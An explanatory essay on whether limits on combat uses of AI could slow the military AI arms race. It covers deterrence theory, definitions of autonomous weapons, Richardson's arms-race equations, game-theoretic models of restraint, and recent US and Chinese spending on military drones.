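# Deterrence and the military AI arms race: could limits on combat uses slow it?

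## What do deterrence, autonomy and a limit on use mean?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for jobs ranging from sorting satellite images to steering weapons. Its most disputed use is in autonomous weapons, which pick and attack their own targets once someone has switched them on. The major powers say they build such weapons to deter one another, meaning to discourage attack. Each build-up also gives the others a reason to build more, and about a decade of United Nations talks has yet to produce a treaty. Some governments and researchers are therefore considering narrower rules on particular uses of AI in combat. Such rules might make war safer, slow the arms race, or both. Distinguishing these effects requires a few terms that strategists and lawyers use precisely.

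### Deterrence

Deterring an adversary means convincing it that acting would leave it worse off. Schaub (2009) describes the adversary as comparing the expected values of complying and defying, so a threat works if it makes the expected value of defying lower than that of complying. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when an island lines its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles. Deterrence by punishment threatens damage in return, as when an island that cannot stop a landing threatens to wreck the invader's ports afterwards. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder named the two types. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he tried to join two subjects that strategists had mostly kept apart, deterring an attack and fighting one off.

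The odds matter as much as the stakes. In the form found in Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory*, an attacker holds back when

(chance that the defender carries out the threat × its cost) > (chance that the attack succeeds × its benefit).

In an invented example, the island is worth 100 to the attacker and an invasion has a 60 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain is 60. The defender threatens damage of 200, but the attacker sees only a 20 per cent chance that the defender would follow through. The expected loss is 40, so the attacker invades. Threatening damage of 250 would raise the expected loss only to 50. Convincing the attacker that the original threat has a 40 per cent chance of being carried out would raise it to 80, which is enough to deter the invasion. Coastal defences can also deter it through denial. If they halve the chance of a successful landing, the expected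 gain falls to 30, below the original expected loss of 40.

So a threat has to be credible. Threats of punishment are often hard to believe, because carrying them out may hurt the defender as well. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how a state could make such threats believable. One of his examples was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to hold the city but large enough that its destruction would have drawn the United States into the war. Threats of denial are easier to believe, since troops under attack have a strong reason to shoot back.

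The attacker must also know about the threat. Both probabilities in the formula are the attacker's own estimates, so a weapon it has never heard of changes neither. For example, a secret minefield may sink an invasion fleet, but it will not deter the attacker from sending the fleet.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of stability

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt a response, even if neither wants a war. States can seldom avoid this effect when they protect themselves. Jervis took the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful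 navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis calls them half right, because the German navy was an anti-British instrument but the British often overlooked how their own ships looked to Germany.

How much trouble the dilemma causes depends partly on cost. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If $0.50 is enough, one side's extra $100 million leads the other to spend $50 million, the first replies with perhaps $25 million, and the build-up shrinks until it stops. If it takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and so on. Strategists use the term "arms-race stability" for the degree to which neither side gains by building more or faster in peacetime.

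Timing is a separate matter. With the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to wait? Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. (Jervis's own phrase is "short-run stability".)

Arms-race stability and crisis stability often go together, but one can be poor while the other is fairly good, as happened at sea in 1914. On land, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win an irreversible advantage, which gave them a strong reason to attack early. By Jervis's account, no one believed this at sea, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made a rush at the enemy's harbours hopeless, and each navy prepared to defend itself. Crisis stability at sea was therefore fairly good, but arms-race stability was poor, since Britain and Germany had spent years building these navies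 against each other. A limit on AI weapons could likewise improve one kind of stability without changing the other.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department uses almost the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition depends on the human operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Some people count landmines as autonomous weapons (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*), though the directive excludes mines.

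Several familiar weapons fall outside the definition. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, chooses the target and fires. Homing missiles such as the heat-seeking AIM-9, which first saw combat in 1958 according to the think tank CNAS (2021), steer themselves toward an aircraft that the pilot has already chosen. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

Under the directive, a weapon that picks out its own targets can still be semi-autonomous, provided that an operator has chosen the "specific target group". CNAS gives the example of an American anti-armour submunition. A missile was meant to release several of them over a concentration of vehicles, and each would select a vehicle to attack. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, regards the new definition of "specific target group" as the most significant clarification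 in the 2023 text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, because a weapon sent to find any tank of that model would be choosing the target itself.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. It is not a weapon, because it applies no force. Blanchard and Bruun divide an attack into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can be used earlier, when staff decide which targets to list.

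### Three hard cases

Many warships carry an automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles. The best known is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and has since been adopted by more than twenty other countries. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it has hit them, all without operator input during the engagement. It is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, even if a sailor can switch it off, because the Pentagon counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons, because a ban using this definition would take away a defence that navies have relied on for over forty years, mostly against missiles and military aircraft and in places with few civilians.

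The second case is a drone that loses its radio link and finishes its attack alone. Jamming makes this a practical problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats this sort of "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous for the whole engagement. The directive does not discuss lost links, but its test of who picked the target can still classify the drone. If the operator had marked a particular tank before the link failed and the drone flies into that tank, it has behaved like a homing missile. If it searches for something else that resembles a tank, it is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon classes a weapon as autonomous if it has any autonomous mode, so a drone that can search for its own targets counts as autonomous even when its link works.

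Software that ranks targets for a person to approve is a decision-support system, so a rule about autonomous weapons does not cover it. The distinction may matter less to the people being targeted. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill them at once. When ranking software makes the same mistake, someone has to act on it first, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person can become a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. The software still counts as decision support if a person approves the target, regardless of how long they spend on the decision.

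Removing the approval step does change whether a ranking program counts as part of an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed to describe them as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this loose wording could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed data to an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a ranking program used as an office tool in one headquarters might count as part of a weapon in another.

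### How autonomous, not whether

Citing cases like these, Horowitz and Kahn (2026), both former Pentagon officials or advisers, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They see autonomy as a spectrum, with a weapon's place on it set by both the technology and the choices people make when they use it. They complain that people apply the same few terms to a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and to a machine out of *The Terminator*. They trace part of this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to a difference between what the company's chief executive meant by "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's own term.

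Comparing Phalanx with a weapon that Ukraine reportedly used about two years ago illustrates their point. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, reports that ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets, and his side could expect everything in the selected area to be dead. Both weapons pass the test for autonomy, but Phalanx fires at objects rushing towards a ship while its crew stands by, whereas the drones attacked people across an area without a human selecting them.

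Still, a rule has to prohibit some conduct, and calling autonomy a spectrum does not settle which conduct. The answer may be to set limits at points along the spectrum. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, kept a yes-or-no definition but also listed things states could restrict: the types of target, how long the weapon operates, how wide an area it covers and how many attacks it makes on its own. These are all measures of degree. Negotiators can accept most of what Horowitz and Kahn argue and still write a rule, as long as the rule does not depend on the word "autonomous" alone.

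### Scope and forum

Anyone proposing a limit has to choose its scope and its forum, and the two choices are easy to confuse. Scope is whether the rule covers a whole class of weapon or one use of it. Forum is whether all states negotiate the rule or only a few rivals do.

Lawyers and arms controllers distinguish use restrictions from possession limits. A use restriction is a rule on what a weapon or system may be used for, whoever owns it, while a possession limit is a rule on which weapons, or how many, a state may build or hold. The December 2025 draft had both. Its use restriction would have forbidden attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. Its possession limit would have had states refrain from making or stockpiling any autonomous weapon that they could not use lawfully, apart from a minimum for training and countermeasures.

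Whether a treaty is open to all states or only to two rivals doesn't determine whether it bans a weapon or limits its use. The drafts above come from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose talks are open to all its member states and which decides by consensus, and much of their content concerns use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a prohibition on the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that had carried soldiers would be off limits, because it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon reaches it. Two rivals can go much further than a rule on use. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all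 their ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

A limit's scope most directly affects the competition to build weapons. If every state accepted the Red Cross rule on military objects, any of them could still buy ten thousand autonomous drones for use against tanks. Whether states bought fewer drones would depend on how much of the drones' value came from the uses they had given up. A limit on possession would restrict the purchase itself, but for a weapon like the lost-link drone, whether a state possesses a banned weapon may depend on a single software mode.

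## Why can a wish only to deter end in a race?

A limit slows weapons purchases only if it addresses the reasons for them, and the reason governments and manufacturers usually give is deterrence. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, told The New York Times for *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI weapons as a deterrent. He expects wars between superpowers to dwindle if someone builds "the things that deter warfare effectively enough". Luckey sells such weapons, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

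Spelled out, the case for building goes like this:

1. Autonomy gives a force speed, numbers and resistance to jamming.
2. A side without autonomous weapons could not deny victory to a rival that had them.
3. Nobody outside can see what the rival's software does, so a prudent government assumes the worst.
4. Therefore it should build.

Two rival governments can both accept all of this reasoning even if each only wants to avoid being attacked.

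### Speed, numbers and jamming

Luckey (2025), in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk, makes the military case for AI weapons by imagining two versions of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the first, American forces use up their precision munitions in eight days and the island falls within weeks. In the second, allied drones already in the region take off within seconds and shoot down missiles and bombers, while uncrewed submarines and ships attack the fleet, and no Chinese soldier gets ashore. Luckey's AI-piloted fighters react faster than a human pilot could. They can also far outnumber pilots, since a war on this scale would involve too many machines for each to have its own operator. And jamming the radio link can disable a remotely piloted drone, but not one that can operate on its own.

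Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's paper, that a state that can strike precisely and cheaply does not have to mobilise a large army to make its threats credible.

These advantages are real, but they are open to both sides, and one of them may favour China. Luckey calls AI the only possible way to keep up with China's numbers, and puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 232 times that of the United States. A country with that much industry is also well placed to build drones. According to The New York Times, China can already produce autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match. Speed also brings risk, since Mishra and colleagues warn that the same weapons create new openings for unintended escalation.

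Limited autonomy can protect a drone against jamming by letting it finish an attack on a target its operator marked before the link was lost. An army that wanted only this protection could stop at that level of autonomy, but it could not then send drones into a jammed area to look for new targets.

### Must a rival match them?

If the second premise is true, autonomous weapons are necessary and not just useful. In Luckey's scenario, the Americans lose because they lack weapons and ships or aircraft to carry them. Larger stocks of ordinary missiles and mines would also ease that shortage, though crews would still be scarce. Luckey compares autonomous weapons with the present American arsenal, but it would be fairer to compare them with whatever else the same money would buy.

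Denial also doesn't require the defender to have the same weapons as the attacker. An island can stop an invasion fleet without having one, and guns, nets and jammers may stop a swarm of drones more cheaply than a second swarm. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives castles and siege trains as a historical case of two sides racing with different tools. This doesn't refute the premise, because some automatic defence is hard to avoid if attacking drones arrive faster than a crew can respond. Navies adopted the Phalanx gun for the same reason. But a state that needs autonomous defences doesn't necessarily need every kind of autonomous weapon.

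Luckey has also described deterrence in inconsistent ways. He spoke to The New York Times of "mutually assured destruction", a form of deterrence by punishment that both sides can have at once. In a TED talk he said that Anduril deters conflict by making sure adversaries "know they can't compete", but two rivals cannot both have that kind of superiority. If Beijing defined its safety in the same way, no level of arms would satisfy both Beijing and Washington. Both could have deterrence by denial, using weapons that only block an attack, as mined beaches do, as long as each could tell that the other's weapons were of that kind.

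### Assuming the worst

States mostly can't tell whether a rival's military software is meant for defence or attack. Satellites can count ships and missile silos, but they can't photograph the code that determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that secrecy about these weapons makes it hard to distinguish defensive ones from offensive ones. He adds that this secrecy increases the advantage of moving first, and that Chinese military strategy stresses seizing the initiative before an adversary can react. Jervis called the combination of indistinguishable weapons and an advantage in attacking first "doubly dangerous", because it gives states a reason to attack and no way to arm for defence without alarming others.

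Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, helped set up the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with AI. He told The New York Times that he fears a spiral in which armies field "untested, unsafe and unproven systems" because "we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us".

Governments that assume the worst, though, can be badly wrong. The New York Times reports that in 2014 Russian planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. An armed uncrewed vehicle that the Russian military tried out in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. Anyone who took the plan at face value would have prepared for something much better than that vehicle.

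Sacks's article brings out a second difficulty. Commanders can trust an autonomous weapon only as far as its makers have tested it, and real combat often falls outside the tests. A consistently pessimistic government would therefore assume the worst about its own software too, which is a reason to hold back. Pessimism about the rival persists because a defence ministry that overestimates an enemy wastes money, while one that underestimates it may lose a war.

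Even if all three premises are granted, they do not establish what or how much to build. Research, counter-drone defences or spare factory capacity might answer the threat as well as a large fleet of attack drones. The argument also treats the rival's forces as fixed, but the rival is reasoning the same way and will respond to whatever its neighbour buys.

### Showing a weapon without giving it away

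A state that does build weapons must then decide how much to reveal about them. Luckey argues that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win. Keeping a weapon secret can't settle that disagreement, but the weapon may stop working once everyone has seen it.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) give an example from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets found countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability they had lost. That ability could not deter anyone while it was secret, and merely telling the Soviets about it would not have helped much, since they had good reason to suspect a bluff.

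Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when someone could duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond. Two cases from their earlier essay fit this conclusion. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The interception method was not unusual, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their habits. In the same decade, according to East German intelligence, the Americans had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command. They kept it secret because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

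By this test a state would show off its drones and hide their software. Rivals can build large numbers of drones too, and defences against them take time. But a technique for recognising camouflaged vehicles might fail within weeks once the enemy knew how it worked. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends letting the rival learn what a weapon can do but keeping the technical data back. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy head, stated the policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

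Complete secrecy can also keep crews from practising with a weapon in realistic conditions, and Holmes points out that they may then use it badly.

Showing some weapons while hiding others may strengthen deterrence and speed up the arms race. Sacks expects Chinese observers who see a new American autonomous weapon to infer that the United States is hiding better ones, and he considers this a reason to show it. But planners in Beijing would then have to prepare for the weapons they infer. A display can also provoke a direct reaction, as when American officials pressed companies to speed up after a parade of Chinese drones in September 2025.

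### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, began to describe this kind of reaction in equations while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let x and y be the arms of two countries. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, or how much a country's existing arms slow further growth. The terms g and h stand for grievances that would lead each country to arm regardless of what the other did.

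The two arsenals settle at a stable level only if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl). Otherwise each addition provokes a larger one, and both arsenals grow without limit.

Suppose the two countries are identical, so that k = l, a = b and g = h. At the balance point neither arsenal is changing and x equals y, so 0 = kx − ax + g, which gives

x = g / (a − k)

With a = 0.4, g = 10 and k = 0.30, each side ends up with 10 / 0.10 = 100 units of arms. At that level, each side adds 30 units a year in response to the rival's 100 and 10 more out of grievance, while fatigue removes 40. If each side becomes somewhat more easily alarmed, so that k rises to 0.36, the balance point moves to 10 / 0.04 = 250. A one-fifth rise in k multiplies arms by two and a half because the level of arms depends on the gap between a and k, which has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04. At k = 0.40 the gap closes and there is no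 balance point.

If only one country becomes more alarmed, the other still has to arm. With k = 0.36 for the first country and l = 0.30 for the second, the first settles at about 146 units and the second at about 135, even though the second country's attitude has not changed.

A race does not require grievance either. If the grievance terms g and h are zero, neither side would arm if the other were unarmed. Both arsenals then shrink towards zero when fatigue outweighs reaction, but any initial stock keeps growing when reaction is the stronger of the two. In this model, two states that want only to deter each other can therefore end up in a race.

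Countries respond to each other's arms with a delay, because they need time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) add this delay to the model in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. They prove that a long enough delay makes the balance unstable even when ab > kl, and that the longest delay it can withstand is a third of what an earlier analysis had found. For the identical countries above, with k = 0.30 and time in years, their formula gives a limit of about 2.2 years. If the delay is longer, the two sides overshoot in turn, by more each time.

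A third country can also set off a race. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. If each country reacts to the others' combined arms with k = 0.30 and has a fatigue of 0.40, any two alone are stable because the reaction is weaker than the fatigue. With all three, the total reaction is 0.60, which exceeds the fatigue, and all three arsenals grow without limit.

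Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their spending grew exponentially, which he took as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of a country's own arms industry, or because both countries are arming against a third. Smith's survey of later work finds limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. They showed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. The model is also harder to test on AI weapons because their budgets are partly secret.

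So the equations are more useful for finding where to intervene than for predicting quantities. Settling a dispute would lower g. A limit on the most alarming uses of a weapon might lower k, and near the threshold even a small reduction would shrink the arsenals considerably. Lowering k from 0.36 back to 0.30, for example, takes each side from 250 units to 100. If the limit left the rival just as worried as before, neither k nor the arsenals would change.

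### Restraint as a repeated game

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The other influential model of arms races, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players who do think. Each chooses whether to build or to hold back, and four payoffs cover the possible results:

- T (temptation): build while the rival holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
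- P (punishment): both build.
- S (sucker's payoff): hold back while the rival builds.

Each side prefers building alone (T) to mutual restraint (R), mutual restraint to both building (P), and both building to holding back alone (S). Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both build, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, includes a scenario of this kind about lethal autonomous weapons. In it, a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to a limit, and the worst is to keep to the limit while the rival secretly accelerates.

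Restraint becomes possible if the two play again and again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It will be low if the government is impatient or expects a war soon. Suppose that both sides hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both build for good. A state that never cheats receives R every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. A state whose cheating stays hidden for n rounds receives T in each of them and P from then on. Its total is

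[T(1 − δ^n) + Pδ^n] / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when R ≥ T − (T − P)δ^n. Rearranged, this is

δ^n ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a cheating state gains in each round before it is discovered, and the denominator is what it loses in each round afterward. On the left, δ^n is the weight the state gives today to the moment of discovery, so faster detection can make up for impatience.

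We can compare a broad ban on autonomous weapons with a limit on one use of them. We assume the forbidden use brings little military gain but a lot of danger to both sides if both adopt it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Broad ban | Limit on one use |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 3.5 |
| R | 3 | 3 |
| P | 2 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| (T − R) / (T − P) | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Lowest δ that sustains restraint, n = 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
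| Lowest δ that sustains restraint, n = 4 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

For a state with δ = 0.8, honest restraint is worth 15 under either agreement. Cheating on the broad ban is worth 13 if the rival finds out after one round, so the ban holds. If the rival takes four rounds to find out, cheating is worth almost 19 and the ban collapses. With the same four-round delay, cheating on the narrow limit is worth only about 12, so that agreement holds, and it would still hold if discovery took seven rounds.

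The formula covers the temptation to cheat but not the fear of being cheated, so it does not include S. That fear matters when a state decides whether to sign at all. With δ = 0.8 and four hidden rounds, an honest state expects to do better under the broad ban than with no agreement only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below about 46 per cent. For the narrow limit, the threshold is about 77 per cent. Good inspection would help in both cases by reducing n.

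These results depend largely on the payoffs chosen. A broad ban might save far more money and avoid far more danger than a narrow one, and if its R were 4 instead of 3, the δ it needs for n = 4 would fall from 0.90 to 0.76. The narrow limit's T is low because the forbidden use is worth little, so giving it up may hardly change what a state buys. The game shows which promise is easier to keep, but it doesn't measure how much building either one prevents.

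The model lacks some features of real negotiations. It has no third player, but Washington and Beijing might each honour a limit towards the other and still build because of Moscow. Nobody in a real negotiation knows the payoffs, either. An army may believe that a weapon is worth 5 when it is worth 3.5, and may learn the true value only by fighting with it. The model also leaves out false alarms, although a wrong accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

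The game's largest omission may be domestic politics. It treats each state as one person with one set of preferences, but some researchers cited by Smith, including Dieter Senghaas, think a country arms itself far more because of its internal politics than because of its rival's moves. If an arms programme continues because a manufacturer or a branch of the armed forces wants it to, restraint by the rival will not end it.

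### When assurance is enough

Sometimes a state would prefer not to use a dangerous weapon even if it could get away with it. The situation is then a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. No hunter gains by leaving for a hare while the others stay, so a hunter leaves only if he thinks the others will leave too.

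The payoff for mutual restraint (R) is now higher than the payoff for building while the other side holds back (T). Two sides that expect restraint from each other will both hold back, with no reason to cheat openly or in secret, but both will build if each expects the other to. Shanahan's fear fits this pattern if, as seems likely, neither army wants untested weapons and each fields them only because it suspects the other of doing so.

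Assurance is enough here, but a state may need a lot of it. If T falls from 3.5 to 2.5 and the other payoffs of the narrow limit stay the same, then in a single round holding back is worth 3q and building is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), where q is the chance that the rival holds back. A state should therefore hold back only if q is at least two-thirds. If T falls to 1.5, so that using the weapon alone is clearly a bad idea, 40 per cent is enough. Confidence-building measures can raise q. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. They help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that feels sure of its rival's restraint has even more to gain by cheating.

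Cobben and colleagues associate races for new capabilities with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Yet when they had a language model match AI risks to games, each risk that involved several actors fitted three games on average. To work out which game the major powers are playing, a negotiator could ask whether each state would still want a particular use of AI if it knew for certain that its rival had given that use up. If one state would stop once reassured but the other would take the chance to get ahead, assurances alone would leave the first exposed.

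## How far has the competition gone, and is it an arms race?

In Richardson's equations, each country buys weapons because the other has them. Something like this seems to have happened after September 2025, when Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a military parade in Beijing that included drones that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon then judged its own combat drone programme to be behind China's. Officials pushed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril began producing Fury, a self-flying jet that resembles the Chinese drones, at a new factory in Ohio. Production started three months early, which one defence official described as part of an effort to close the gap.

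### What the parade changed

The dates support only part of this story. Fury belongs to an Air Force programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany piloted fighters. The Air Force picked it as one of two finalists in April 2024, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports that Anduril announced the factory in January 2025 and planned to start production there in July 2026. Both decisions came before the parade, so the parade can explain at most the three months gained on that schedule.

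Competition at home may also account for some of that time, since a company hoping for a large order has its own reasons to be early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* reports that when production began, General Atomics had its own aircraft in the programme and the Air Force had not said how many it would buy.

General Atomics and Anduril both won production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft in June 2026, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. Anduril's first Ohio-built Fury left the production line on 27 July. By September the Air Force wanted at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, more than it had recently planned, as well as 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9, which a crew flies by remote control (Trevithick,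 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

None of this makes Fury an autonomous weapon. Defense News calls it "semi-autonomous", and the *Directory* lists no details of its planned sensors or weapons because none are public. An aircraft that can take off and hold formation by itself may still rely on a person to choose its target. The drones in Beijing may too, so the Pentagon was comparing itself with aircraft whose most important feature, whether they choose their own targets, couldn't be seen at the parade.

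### American money

The American budget is the best public measure of the build-up, although most of its figures combine remotely piloted drones with autonomous ones. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that works with American commandos to test drones, up from $226 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase, about 240-fold, as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The money would exceed the military budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026).

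Much of it would not buy autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training. Ars Technica lists uses that include training drone operators, logistics and defences against drones. The amount left for weapons that choose their own targets is not public. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the group, told a conference that all the group's systems are classified.

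The request also depended on a bill that might not pass. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget (Breaking Defense, 2026, *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'*). The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested giving up some traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the package failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). His planned Autonomous Warfare Command relied on the same bill for its start-up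 money (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that he thought a much smaller bill might still be possible. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises the Senate's draft budget, which sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG.

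| Amount | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $13 billion | Autonomous systems | Pentagon's previous request | The New York Times |
| $226 million | DAWG | Received for fiscal 2026 | Breaking Defense |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG, including remotely piloted drones and training | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Breaking Defense |
| $75 billion | All drones and defences against them, including the DAWG money | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Bloomberg Government |
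| $6.2 billion | Drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for DAWG | Senate draft, November 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee |

If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would receive about 7 per cent of what the administration asked for. That would still be almost eighteen times its previous budget. The same draft includes $11.1 billion to buy F-35 fighters, which carry a pilot.

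In the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee objects to one-time money, not to drones, because manufacturers need steady orders before they will expand. It notes that almost a year after Congress passed its last reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money.

Replicator, an earlier American drone programme, also promised more than it delivered. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to field vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones as a counter to China. By 2025 it was "limping along" without a permanent home or consistent funding, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), and DAWG absorbed it late in 2025. Marks has since described visiting a special forces unit that was working with six to eight drone systems, each requiring separate skills. Chinese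 officials who judged the American drone force by the Pentagon's announcements would have overestimated it.

### What China is buying

China publishes no comparable budget, though some researchers told The New York Times that it spends about as much on military AI as the United States does. But its army, the People's Liberation Army, publicly advertises for suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the army published in 2023 and 2024.

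Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are experiments. None is for a major weapon system. The targeting requests mostly concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, for example by using AI to pick out submarines from sonar recordings. One request is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requested work is sensing or decision support.

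The absence of major weapons from this sample is weak evidence of restraint, because the sample excludes classified purchases and Probasco and colleagues largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study. The requests also don't show which products worked or reached a military unit.

The requests are more useful as evidence of motive. The many requests for ways to find American ships and submarines, and to counter American satellites, are consistent with China reacting to the United States. China's interest in decision-support systems also comes from its military leaders' doubts about their own officers' judgement, which they hope software can compensate for. They would still have that reason to buy such systems if the American arsenal stopped growing.

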